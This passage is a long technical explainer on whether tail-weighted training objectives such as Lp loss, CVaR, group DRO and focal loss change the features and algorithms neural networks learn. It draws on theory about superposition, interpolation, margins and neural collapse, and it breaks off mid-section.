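# How tail-weighted training objectives change the internal mechanisms a model learns

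## What tail-weighted objectives are, and what would count as a changed mechanism

Machine-learning models learn by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong their outputs are. The loss is nearly always an average over the training examples, so a model that does very well on 99 examples and fails badly on the hundredth can still have a low loss. Tail-weighted objectives give more weight to high-error examples, or to the high-error parts of an output, than a plain average does. The "tail" is the far end of the distribution of losses, where the few worst cases sit. Developers use these objectives when rare failures matter a great deal, for instance when a classifier works for most people but fails for a small group.

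Suppose we train two copies of a network on the same bird photographs, one to minimize its average error and the other to minimize its worst errors, and both name 95 percent of new birds correctly. The second copy might have the same internal mechanisms as the first, with a few numbers near the output raised or lowered. Or it might recognize something in the pictures that the first doesn't, or combine what it recognizes by a different procedure. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures. To find out which of these changes tail weighting produces, we need precise definitions of both the objectives and the mechanisms.

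### The objectives and their weights

Write $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$ and $N$ for the number of examples. Average-loss training, also known as empirical risk minimization or ERM, minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i .$$

Every example has weight $1/N$. For each example, the training algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises that example's loss fastest. It then moves the parameters in the direction opposite the weighted sum of these gradients, so doubling an example's weight doubles its contribution to the sum.

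*Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (Hu, Wang and Lyu, 2022) separates the individual loss, which scores one example, from the aggregate loss, which combines the scores over the dataset. A training objective can emphasize the tail by changing the individual loss and still averaging the scores, or by keeping the individual loss and replacing the average.

The Lp loss reshapes the individual loss. If $e_i$ is the error on example $i$, it is

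$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert e_i\rvert^{p}.$$

L2 is mean squared error, and L4 is the mean fourth power of the error. The slope of $\lvert e\rvert^p$ has magnitude $p\lvert e\rvert^{p-1}$, which is the magnitude of the slope of the squared error times $(p/2)\lvert e\rvert^{p-2}$. Training under an Lp loss therefore amounts to training under squared error with each example weighted in proportion to $\lvert e\rvert^{p-2}$, and the weights change as the errors change. Ene, Nguyen and Vladu (2025), in *Improved $\ell_{p}$ Regression via Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares*, use this fact to build a fast regression algorithm that solves a series of weighted least-squares problems and recomputes the weights between rounds. When a model has many outputs, the mean is taken over outputs as well as examples, so the "tail" can be one badly wrong output among a hundred good ones.

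For example, suppose a model makes four errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. The table shows how strongly the large error pulls on the model's output, first relative to one small error and then as a share of the total pull. It includes mean absolute error (L1) for comparison, and CVaR, the average over the worst cases, which the next paragraphs define.

| Objective | Pull of the 1.0 error relative to one 0.1 error | Its share of the total pull |
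|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 25% |
| L2 | 10 | 77% |
| L4 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| CVaR at α = 0.25 | the small errors have no pull | 100% |

Mean squared error already leans towards large errors, then. What L4 adds is a further factor of 100.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average. It minimizes the loss under the worst reweighting of the data that the designer allows:

$$\max_{q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell_i .$$

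The weights $q_i$ are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the permitted weightings. DRO's behavior depends on how large this set is. DRO is average-loss training if the set contains only the equal weighting, and it puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss if the set contains every weighting.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure familiar from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. It is a special case of DRO. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it with one restriction on the weights:

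$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{with}\quad 0\le q_i\le \frac{1}{\alpha N},\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i=1 .$$

This gives the average of the worst cases because the weighted sum is largest when the examples with the highest losses each get the maximum weight the cap allows, starting from the highest, until the weights sum to 1. That takes $\alpha N$ examples, all with the same weight (if $\alpha N$ is not a whole number, the last example gets a partial weight). With four examples and $\alpha=0.25$, the cap is 1, so the highest-loss example gets all the weight. With $\alpha=1$, the cap is $1/N$, so the result is the ordinary average. Some papers, such as *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026), define the tail size as $1-\alpha$, so a CVaR at 0.95 there is a CVaR at 0.05 here.

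Other uncertainty sets give softer weightings. Levy and colleagues also study one that limits the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the weights are from equal. With this set, an example's weight rises steadily with its loss above a threshold, whereas under CVaR it jumps from zero to the cap.

Group DRO uses the designer's knowledge of where failures lie. The designer sorts the examples into groups beforehand, and the objective is the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

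$$\max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i ,$$

where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, derive this from DRO by letting the uncertainty set contain every mixture of the groups. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture can be worse than the worst single group. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training pictures, of which only 56 show waterbirds against a land background. Under average-loss training those 56 have about 1.2 percent of the weight between them. When they form the worst group under group DRO they have all of it, and the weight of each rises about 86-fold.

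Focal loss applies to classifiers, which output a probability for each possible answer. The usual individual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, $-\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, multiply it by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes confident and correct:

$$-(1-p_i)^{\gamma}\log p_i .$$

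*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced focal loss for training detectors that check around 100,000 locations in an image. Nearly all of these locations are easy background, and their small losses together swamped the losses from the few locations with objects. Focal loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy loss by $(1-p_i)^\gamma$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. With $\gamma=2$, this factor is 0.01 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.25 at 0.5. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) treats focal loss as a reweighted average of the cross-entropy losses, with these factors as the weights.

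That is right for the loss but only roughly right for the gradient, because the factor changes as the model changes, which adds a second term. Calculated from the derivative that Lin and colleagues give, an example's gradient under focal loss is about 0.029 times its cross-entropy value at a probability of 0.9, about 0.60 times at 0.5, and about 1.2 times at 0.1. Focal loss therefore weakens the gradient from easy examples and slightly strengthens it from some hard ones. The gradient from an example at 0.1 is 9 times as large as from one at 0.9 under cross-entropy, and about 380 times as large under focal loss.

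The word "robust" causes some confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. In classical statistics, a robust method reduces the influence of extreme points because they are probably mistakes. *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration* (Holland and Hamada, 2024) compares that tradition with a newer one, which emphasizes difficult points. All tail-weighted objectives belong to the newer tradition. Their weakness is that they also give more weight to wrongly labelled examples, which have high loss.

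Changing the training objective also does not always change the resulting model. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a model that errs on 5 percent of cases has errors in half of its worst 10 percent, so its CVaR at 0.1 is 0.5. In general, the CVaR is the error rate divided by $\alpha$, up to a ceiling of 1, so any model that minimizes the error rate also minimizes the CVaR. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends this result from CVaR and DRO to a wide family of objectives. Tail weighting can make a difference only where the loss varies by degree and improving the worst cases worsens results elsewhere, a tradeoff Holland and Hamada use in defining a difficult example.

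### Features, circuits and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation, and the pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. Researchers who study network internals usually describe representations in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the activations track, such as a curve in a picture or the grammatical number of a word. Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three without firmly committing to any.

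Elhage and colleagues treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If two features have strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and directions $W_1$ and $W_2$, the representation is $x_1W_1+x_2W_2$. A layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely present, the networks represented more than two, using directions that were no longer perpendicular.

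This packing is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. For example, five directions spread evenly round a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. When features are rare and seldom occur together, these false readings are small and isolated, and a nonlinear step that sets low values to zero can remove many of them.

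The loss in this experiment multiplied each feature's squared error by an importance value, and these values determined which features kept a direction when the network had too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Weights in a loss can therefore determine what a network represents, at least in a very small network. But Elhage and colleagues fixed the weight for each feature before training, whereas the weights in a tail-weighted objective change throughout training as the errors change. Further evidence is needed to show that these changing weights have the same effect.

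A circuit is a set of internal components that together produce a given behaviour, and its mechanism is the computation it carries out. For example, a circuit might output "waterbird" when it detects both a beak and a webbed foot. This computation is distinct from the layout of the components. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines circuits, representations and interpretations as separate levels of description, and examines when two interpretations count as the same. Computation can also occur in superposition, where a network shares neurons among several nonlinear functions and so computes more of them than it has neurons.

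### Three levels of change

Networks with the same behaviour can differ a great deal inside. Some differences are trivial, such as swapping two neurons along with their connections, which rearranges the weights but leaves every output unchanged. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses networks with several layers but no nonlinear steps, which are simple enough to solve exactly, and shows that networks with the same function and the same minimal error can have different representations. These networks differ in what a linear decoder can read from them and in how well they withstand noise. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines networks that draw a picture of a skull, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. Ordinary training produces a network that gets every pixel right but uses two separate, tangled pathways to produce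 the two halves of the symmetrical face. Changing one weight at a time reveals this, because the halves distort independently.

A tail-weighted model could well match an otherwise identical model trained on average loss on every score and still work differently. But an internal difference alone is weak evidence that the objective changed the mechanism. According to *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), even two models arbitrarily close to the best possible fit can have dissimilar representations. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds will also usually differ somewhat. A difference between models trained on different objectives has to exceed the spread of these seed differences (the rerun band) before it can be attributed to the objective.

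Suppose it does exceed it. "The mechanism changed" could then mean any of three things, which call for different evidence.

The smallest of these changes is a *readout change*, in which both models represent the same features and differ only in the weights that turn features into an answer. In the bird example, both networks would register the bird's shape and the background, but the tail-weighted one would give shape more weight in its final layer. The natural test is last-layer retraining, which refits only the final layer of the average-loss network on balanced data. If the refitted network does as well on the rare cases as the tail-weighted one, the average-loss network already had the features it needed for them. The tail-weighted network may still use different features, so establishing a readout change also requires that the two representations agree to within the rerun band.

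In a *feature change*, one model represents something that the other does not. For example, the average-loss network might never encode the shape of a bird's foot because the background nearly always indicates the answer. Refitting its final layer would then fail to close the gap. A probe, a small linear classifier that tries to read the feature from the activations, would succeed on the tail-weighted network but do no better than chance on the other. However, probes can mislead. The linear networks above compute exactly the same function but differ in what a decoder can read. A convincing case therefore also requires erasing the feature's direction from the tail-weighted network and checking that its advantage on the rare cases disappears.

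In an *algorithm change*, the features may be the same, but the network combines them differently. One bird network might add up evidence from shape and background, while another might use the background only when the bird is too blurred to identify by shape. An experimenter can tell these apart by copying the background activity from one photograph into the network as it processes another. This shifts the first network's score by about the same amount whatever the bird looks like, but shifts the second network's score only when the bird is blurred. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, used this kind of copying to confirm how a small L4-trained network identifies its inputs.

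The levels can overlap, since a network that gains a feature usually needs some new procedure to use it. They are still worth separating, because a positive result at one level is often mistaken for a result at another. Better accuracy on rare cases is compatible with a change at any of the three levels, and a successful probe does not establish that the network has learned a new algorithm.

### Reweighting, new inputs and new data

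Developers have three different ways to make a model better at its worst cases, though people often discuss them as if they were one. The objectives defined above mostly *reweight existing examples*, changing how much each one counts in training but not its input or correct answer. Adversarial training *generates new worst-case inputs* by searching around each example for a small alteration that makes the model fail, then training on the result. Much safety training *adds data about rare failures*, for instance by collecting dangerous requests and pairing them with refusals.

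Only reweighting the existing training data isolates the effect of the objective. If a model trained on altered images develops new features, the cause may be the images themselves, which contain patterns that the originals lack. Similarly, if a language model learns to detect dangerous requests after seeing thousands of new ones, the cause may be the new examples. In either case, a model trained on the same data to minimize average loss might have learned the same thing.

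Reweighting and input generation are easy to confuse because the term DRO covers both. Its uncertainty set can contain reweightings of the training examples, as in the definitions above, or datasets in which the examples themselves have moved. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) constructs a worst case of the second kind for CVaR with a linear loss. It takes the worst fraction of the points, moves each of them the same distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and leaves the rest in place. This resembles adversarial training, though it is still called DRO.

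Group DRO is a borderline case because it adds no inputs but uses group labels that average-loss training does not. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) compared the methods on twelve object-recognition tasks, using pictures with misleading surroundings. Average-loss training scored an AUC of 0.865, CVaR 0.873 and group DRO 0.911, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random picture containing the object above a random one without it. Fixed weights based on the same group labels scored 0.905, so most of group DRO's gain seems to have come from the labels rather than from minimizing the worst group's loss.

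CVaR fine-tuning of language models raises a related problem, because the model is trained on its own outputs. Those outputs change as the model changes, so training runs with two different objectives soon use different data even if they start from the same set.

Even pure reweighting changes the size of a network's updates as well as which examples it emphasizes. At an error of 0.1, the slope of the squared error is 0.2 and the slope of the fourth power is 0.004, so a network trained under L4 takes far smaller steps once its errors are small, unless the experimenter or the optimizer compensates. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), networks trained with focal loss had larger weights than cross-entropy networks early in training and smaller ones later, with the switch somewhere between epochs 150 and 250 (an epoch is one pass through the data). An internal difference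 between two such networks could therefore come entirely from the size of the updates and not from the emphasis on the tail. A fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate separately for each objective and training both networks until they stop improving.

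## What theory predicts for small networks and for networks that fit every example

Theoretical results seem to disagree about whether tail weighting changes what a network learns. Calculations for tiny networks show that the exponent in the loss can determine how the network lays out its features. Theorems about large networks show that reweighting the training examples doesn't change the solution that training eventually reaches. Most of the disagreement comes from capacity. The tiny networks can't get every example right, and the best way to distribute the remaining error depends on the loss. The large networks have no error left to distribute because they can fit every example.

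### More features than neurons

A linear autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few neurons and is trained to reconstruct it, is about the simplest network that can run short of capacity. Suppose there are $n$ features and each input turns on exactly one of them, at strength 1 (a "one-hot" input). An encoder converts the input into the activations of $d < n$ neurons, and a linear readout computes $n$ outputs from those activations. Ideally, the output for the active feature is 1 and all the others are 0.

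How small can the total squared error be, summed over all the inputs and outputs? Each neuron has a list of $n$ activations, one for each input. Each output also has a target list: output $j$ should be 1 on input $j$ and 0 on the rest. Call this target $e_j$. Because the readout is linear, it can only produce weighted sums of the neurons' $d$ lists. These sums fill a $d$-dimensional subspace $S$, provided that no neuron's list is a combination of the others'. The closest the readout can get to $e_j$ is the perpendicular projection of $e_j$ onto $S$, written $Pe_j$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error that remains is $1-\lVert Pe_j\rVert^2$. Adding this up over the outputs gives

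$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(1-\lVert Pe_j\rVert^2\right)=n-\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(b_k\cdot e_j)^2=n-d,$$

where $b_1,\dots,b_d$ are perpendicular lists of length 1 that span $S$. The inner sum is the squared length of $b_k$, which is 1.

With the best readout for each $S$, the total squared error is always $n-d$. For example, if we squeeze 100 features through 10 neurons, the error is 90 whichever lists the neurons have. Squared error therefore does not favor one way of encoding the features over another.

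Other losses do distinguish between codes. Take three features and two neurons, and consider three possible codes:

- The network gives features 1 and 2 a neuron each and drops feature 3, whose output is always 0.
- Feature 1 has its own neuron, and features 2 and 3 share the other. The readout can't tell which of the two is on, so its best guess is 1/2 for each.
- The three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of the two neurons, like the corners of a triangle. A feature at strength 1 then registers at −1/2 on each of the others. The best readout multiplies these values by 2/3, which gives 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for the other two.

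The last column of the table gives CVaR at α = 1/3, where the loss on an input is its squared error summed over the three outputs.

| Code | Outputs when feature 3 is on | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error | Squared error on the worst third of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop feature 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Features 2 and 3 share a neuron | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | −1/3, −1/3, 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 1/3 |

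All three codes tie under squared error, but the triangle is best under L4 and CVaR. In fact, no linear code of any kind can beat it under L4. Three inputs with three outputs each make nine errors, $r_1,\dots,r_9$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{9} r_i^2\Big)^2\le 9\sum_{i=1}^{9} r_i^4 .$$

The sum of the squares is at least 1 for every code, as shown above, so the sum of the fourth powers is at least 1/9. The triangle reaches this minimum because all nine of its errors have size 1/3. The only other codes that reach it are the triangle with one or more directions reversed. Reversing a direction changes the sign of some errors but not their fourth powers.

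The triangle minimizes CVaR because it has the lowest possible average loss and the same loss on every example. Its CVaR therefore equals its average loss, and no other solution can have a lower CVaR, since the average of the worst cases can't be lower than the average of all cases. The same argument applies to much larger networks that meet both conditions.

L4 and CVaR don't always rank codes the same way, however. If four features share two neurons in pairs, every input has a squared error of 1/2. That is the lowest possible average, so no code has a lower CVaR, even though the network gives the same output for both members of a pair. If the features instead lie along four lines 45 degrees apart, every input still has a squared error of 1/2, but the total fourth-power error falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The rankings differ because L4 here penalizes large errors on single outputs, whereas CVaR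 penalizes inputs whose total error is large. Training on CVaR can therefore leave features merged where L4 would favor superposition.

Linda and Phil analyzed the squared-error case in a 2026 LessWrong post, after Linda had tried and failed to train small networks into superposition with that loss. They compare codes that drop features, merge them, or give each one a random direction. Dropping and merging give the same error, and random directions give a slightly higher one. For 100 features and 10 neurons, the squared errors per input are 0.900 and about 0.908. But they used a single readout scale for all the features, and with the best readout, random directions also reach 0.900, by the projection argument above.

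Linda and Phil acknowledge that their proof is incomplete. They checked that the triangle ties with the simpler codes, as does a tetrahedron for four features in three neurons. They also suspected that every code ties when only one feature is active at a time, and the projection argument confirms this. When two or more features can be active, purely linear codes still tie if the features turn on independently and equally often and the readout can add a constant to each output. But Linda and Phil allow the encoder to be any function, and with several active features a nonlinear encoder can do somewhat better than their formulas suggest, so they don't expect an exact tie in that case.

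The experiments of Elhage and colleagues also appear to conflict with this result, because their small networks packed extra features into superposition even though the loss was a form of squared error. Those networks had a nonlinear step after the readout that set negative values to zero. In the triangle code, a feature at strength 1 gives readings of 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which this step corrects to 1, 0 and 0. The shared-neuron code still can't separate its two features. A nonlinear readout can therefore break the tie in favor of superposition even when the loss doesn't.

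With this step, the network has enough capacity for the task without any more neurons, and the triangle also has zero error on every input. The triangle therefore minimizes squared error, L4 and CVaR, so replacing one of these losses with another doesn't make a different solution better.

### Networks that can fit every example

Large networks often have far more parameters than training examples and can fit every example with essentially zero error, which researchers call interpolation. A parameter setting with zero loss on every example minimizes every weighted average of the losses. But such a network usually has infinitely many zero-loss settings, and they can behave very differently on new data. The example weights could still matter if they affected which of these settings training reaches.

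In early experiments, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a fixed factor, usually so that a rare group counts as much as a common one. The effect of the weights diminished over the training epochs until weighting brought no improvement over average-loss training, according to *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022). *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) reports that this happened in both linear and nonlinear models trained without regularization (a penalty or other restriction that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely). Strong regularization or early stopping restored part of the effect.

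Zhai and colleagues set out to explain this, and for more than fixed weights. They define generalized reweighting as any method that, at each training step $t$, gives example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ and takes a step to reduce

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i^{(t)}\,\ell_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i^{(t)}=1 .$$

The weights can change in any way from step to step. The definition covers importance weighting, CVaR and most other forms of DRO that reweight the training examples. It also covers group DRO, whose usual training algorithm multiplies each group's weight by $\exp(\nu R_g)$ at every step, where $R_g$ is the group's average loss and $\nu$ is a small positive number. Groups with higher losses therefore gain weight relative to the rest.

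The central proof concerns a linear model that predicts $\theta\cdot x$ for an input $x$ and has more parameters than training examples. Under squared error, one step of training is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i^{(t)}\left(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\right)x_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer for example $i$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything that multiplies $x_i$ on the right is just a number. Each update is therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs, and so is the total distance that the parameters have moved from their starting point:

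$$\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(0)}+\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^{(t)}x_i .$$

A model that fits every example must satisfy $N$ equations, one per example, in the $N$ unknowns $c_1,\dots,c_N$. If the inputs are linearly independent, these equations have exactly one solution, which depends on the starting point, the inputs and their right answers, but not on how the examples are weighted. Any reweighting method that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at the same parameters as average-loss training.

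For example, suppose a model has three parameters that all start at zero, and trains on two examples, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), each with the right answer 1. The third parameter never moves because neither example involves it. With equal weights on the examples, the first two parameters approach 1 at the same speed. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first parameter initially moves nine times as fast as the second, but both versions end at (1, 1, 0).

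The same reasoning applies to L4, because its gradient for each example is also a multiple of that example's input. A linear model that reaches zero error under L4 therefore ends at this solution too. In the autoencoder, by contrast, L4 and squared error had different best solutions because the model could not reach zero error.

The proof assumes that the training error goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues show that it will if the learning rate is small enough and every example's weight settles at some positive value. Zhai explains in the doctoral thesis *Contextures* (2025) that the second condition ensures that training never effectively deletes an example. CVaR doesn't obviously meet this condition, because it gives zero weight to all but the worst cases, which change during training. If CVaR training does reach zero error on every example, the linear result still applies, but Zhai and colleagues'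 result doesn't guarantee that it will.

Zhai and colleagues illustrated the result with a linear model of 784 parameters and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They trained the model separately with average loss, importance weighting and group DRO. All three training losses went to zero, and the three models converged to the same parameters. A weak penalty for moving away from the starting point didn't change this. A penalty 100 times as strong stopped the training losses from reaching zero, and the three models then ended with different parameters.

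With a penalty, the best solution does depend on the example weights, because the model has to trade its error on each example against the distance its parameters move. But Zhai and colleagues prove that the weights have little effect unless the penalty noticeably worsens the fit. If the training error of a very wide regularized network stays below $\varepsilon$, its outputs differ from those of an unregularized average-loss network by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

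### What the theorem assumes about neural networks

Zhai and colleagues need several more assumptions to extend the result from linear models to neural networks. They assume that the network is fully connected and extremely wide, and that the weights of its output layer start at zero. Its activation function must be smooth, which excludes the common ReLU because its slope jumps at zero. Training must use squared error and a small learning rate and continue indefinitely, with example weights that settle at positive values. The gradients of the network's output at the training inputs must also be linearly independent, as the inputs themselves must be in the linear case.

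Under these assumptions, the reweighted network and the average-loss network end up with nearly the same output for any test input of length at most 1. The bound on the difference is proportional to width^(−1/4), so making the network 16 times as wide halves the bound.

The proof works by treating the network as a linear model. When a network is wide enough, each parameter has to move only a tiny distance for the network to fit its training data. Its output then stays close to

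$$f^{(0)}(x)+\left(\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}\right)\cdot\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x),$$

where $f^{(0)}$ is the network at the start of training and $\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x)$ is the gradient of its output with respect to its parameters. This is a linear model whose inputs are the gradients, so the earlier argument applies.

In this regime, which researchers call "lazy training", the gradients that serve as the model's features are fixed at initialization, and training only changes how the model combines them. This limits what we can conclude about mechanisms from the theorem, because practical networks usually learn new features. The theorem doesn't cover a network that learns to detect birds' feet because of tail weighting, even if the network fits every training example. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results from this regime might not carry over to networks in general, but they consider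 it a useful guide to networks that are otherwise too hard to analyze.

### Exponential and polynomial tails

Classifiers need a separate argument because cross-entropy never reaches zero. A classifier that gets every training example right can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, so its parameters grow without limit. The class it predicts depends on the direction of the parameters rather than their size, and the direction can converge.

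For a linear classifier with two classes, this direction depends on the margins. An example's margin $m$ is the model's score for the right class, which is positive if the answer is right and grows as the model becomes more confident. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, average-loss training with cross-entropy approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Xu, Ye and Ruan proved that importance weighting leads to the same direction. Wang and colleagues explain that giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including three copies of it, and extra copies don't change the max-margin classifier. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to weights that change during training, provided that the weights don't fade to zero and training converges.

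The result depends on the shape of the loss for examples that the model already gets right. (This is a different "tail" from the one in "tail-weighted": it is the part of the loss curve where the margin is large and the loss is small.) For cross-entropy, the loss at a large margin is approximately $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)} .$$

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect on the loss as reducing the margin by 2.3, which is a big change when the margin is 3 but a negligible one when it is 300. As the margins grow, the weights' effect on the direction disappears.

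Wang and colleagues show that the weights keep their effect if the loss falls polynomially with the margin $m$, for instance as $1/m^{a}$ with $a>0$. If $a=1$, a weight of 10 has the same effect on an example's loss as dividing its margin by 10, however large the margin is. With such polynomial losses, the direction that training approaches depends on the weights, and examples with larger weights tend to get larger margins.

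Lai and Muthukumar (2023), in *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, calculate the size of this effect for idealized data in which the training inputs are perpendicular and equally long. An example with weight $Q$ ends up with a margin $Q^{1/(a+2)}$ times as large as an example with weight 1. With $a=1$ this is the cube root, so a weight of 8 doubles the margin. Wang and colleagues analyze two clusters of points, where one class is $\tau$ times as common as the other in training and the two are equally common in testing. Weighting the rare class by about $\tau^3$, which matches the cube root above, makes the test error approach zero as the problem grows in a suitable way. The max-margin classifier misclassifies at least one in eight test examples when the imbalance is severe enough.

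However, a polynomial loss has little effect without the weights. Lai and Muthukumar also prove that when the data have many more dimensions than examples, linear classifiers trained with a broad family of unweighted exponential and polynomial losses point in nearly the same direction.

Wang and colleagues then tested neural networks, to which their theorems don't strictly apply. One task was to tell cats from dogs with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training data, and the other was to classify hair color in photographs of celebrities, where one of the four groups had only 33 training examples. They kept training after the networks reached 100 percent training accuracy and used ten random seeds for each setting. Importance weights had little effect under cross-entropy but consistently improved test accuracy under a polynomial loss. The weighted polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy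 by up to 9 percent.

Focal loss decays exponentially, like cross-entropy, but faster. For a confident right answer, $1-p$ and $-\log p$ are both approximately $e^{-m}$, so the focal loss is approximately $e^{-(\gamma+1)m}$. We might therefore expect its emphasis on hard examples to stop mattering too once a network fits every example, and a more direct theoretical result supports this.

### Neural collapse under focal loss

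When researchers train a large classifier well beyond the point where it gets every training example right, its last-layer representations tend to settle into a regular pattern called neural collapse. The representations of all the training examples in a class converge to a single point, so two pictures of different waterbirds have the same representation. The class points end up equally far from their common center, and the angles between them, measured from that center, are equal and as large as possible. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, so three classes are 120 degrees apart, as in the autoencoder example, and ten classes are about 96 degrees apart. The weights of the final layer line up with these points, so the network assigns each input to the class with the nearest point.

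Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, prove that focal loss and cross-entropy have the same optimal geometry. They assume that a large network can produce any last-layer representation it needs, so their model lets training choose each example's representation freely. The proof relies on both losses treating all the wrong classes alike. For a given total gap between the right class's score and the wrong classes' scores, the loss is lowest when the wrong classes' scores are all equal. Together with a penalty on the size of the representations and weights, this symmetry forces the classes into the evenly spread arrangement. Switching between the two losses can change the lengths of the class vectors, but not the angles between them.

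Every training example also has the same loss in this arrangement, so there is no tail, and focal loss gives all examples the same weight. As with the autoencoder, a solution with the lowest average loss and equal losses on all examples also has the lowest CVaR. Within this model, replacing average cross-entropy with CVaR or group DRO while keeping the same penalty would not change the best solution.

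The theorem requires equal numbers of examples in each class, a last layer with more dimensions than there are classes, and the penalty, known as weight decay, without which the representations can grow without limit. For focal loss, Zhou and colleagues also have a weaker guarantee that training will find the optimum. They can rule out false optima only where the model already gives the right answer a high enough probability (0.21 is sufficient), although training always reached the collapsed solution in their experiments.

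Zhou and colleagues trained image classifiers of several widths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten balanced classes, using focal loss with $\gamma=3$, cross-entropy and two other losses. In the widest network, trained for 800 epochs, all four losses led to neural collapse, 100 percent training accuracy and nearly the same test accuracy. With narrower networks or shorter training, the losses sometimes gave noticeably different results. This fits the capacity explanation, since those networks hadn't reached the shared optimum.

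The widest networks may still have had different internal mechanisms. Neural collapse describes the last-layer representations of training examples, and those of new examples need not collapse too. Zhou and colleagues also measured ordinary accuracy rather than robustness or performance on other tasks. More importantly, the collapsed representation of a training example depends only on its class. A network that recognizes waterbirds by their feet and a network that recognizes them by the water behind them can therefore have identical last-layer geometry on the training set. The theorem doesn't distinguish between them because it doesn't model the layers that turn the picture into a representation.

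### Stopping before the end

The results for networks that fit every example describe where training ends if it runs long enough. Even linear models approach the max-margin classifier exponentially slowly. In Zhai's thesis, weighted and average-loss linear classifiers trained on the six digit images with an exponential loss still differed slightly in direction when training stopped, by about 0.06 (with each direction scaled to length 1). With a polynomial loss, the gap was above 0.22 and still growing.

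In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) analyze how a network learns before it fits every example. They trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network learned to tell the two common classes apart by step 40 and to separate common classes from rare ones by step 150. It didn't distinguish the two rare classes from each other until step 183. When they weighted each class in inverse proportion to its size, the network improved on all of these distinctions together and had made balanced progress by step 70.

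To explain the order, they study a simplified model with squared error in which the representations are free parameters, as in the neural collapse theorem. Each distinction between classes corresponds to a separate component of the training labels, with a strength $\sigma$ that depends on how many examples involve it. Learning a component takes time proportional to $1/\sigma$. If the common classes have $R$ times as many examples as the rare ones, the distinction between common classes is $\sqrt{R}$ times as strong as the one between rare classes, so the network learns it $\sqrt{R}$ times as fast.

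Weighting the examples changes these speeds. Zhao and Thrampoulidis measure the delay between the first and last components as a fraction of the time taken to learn the first:

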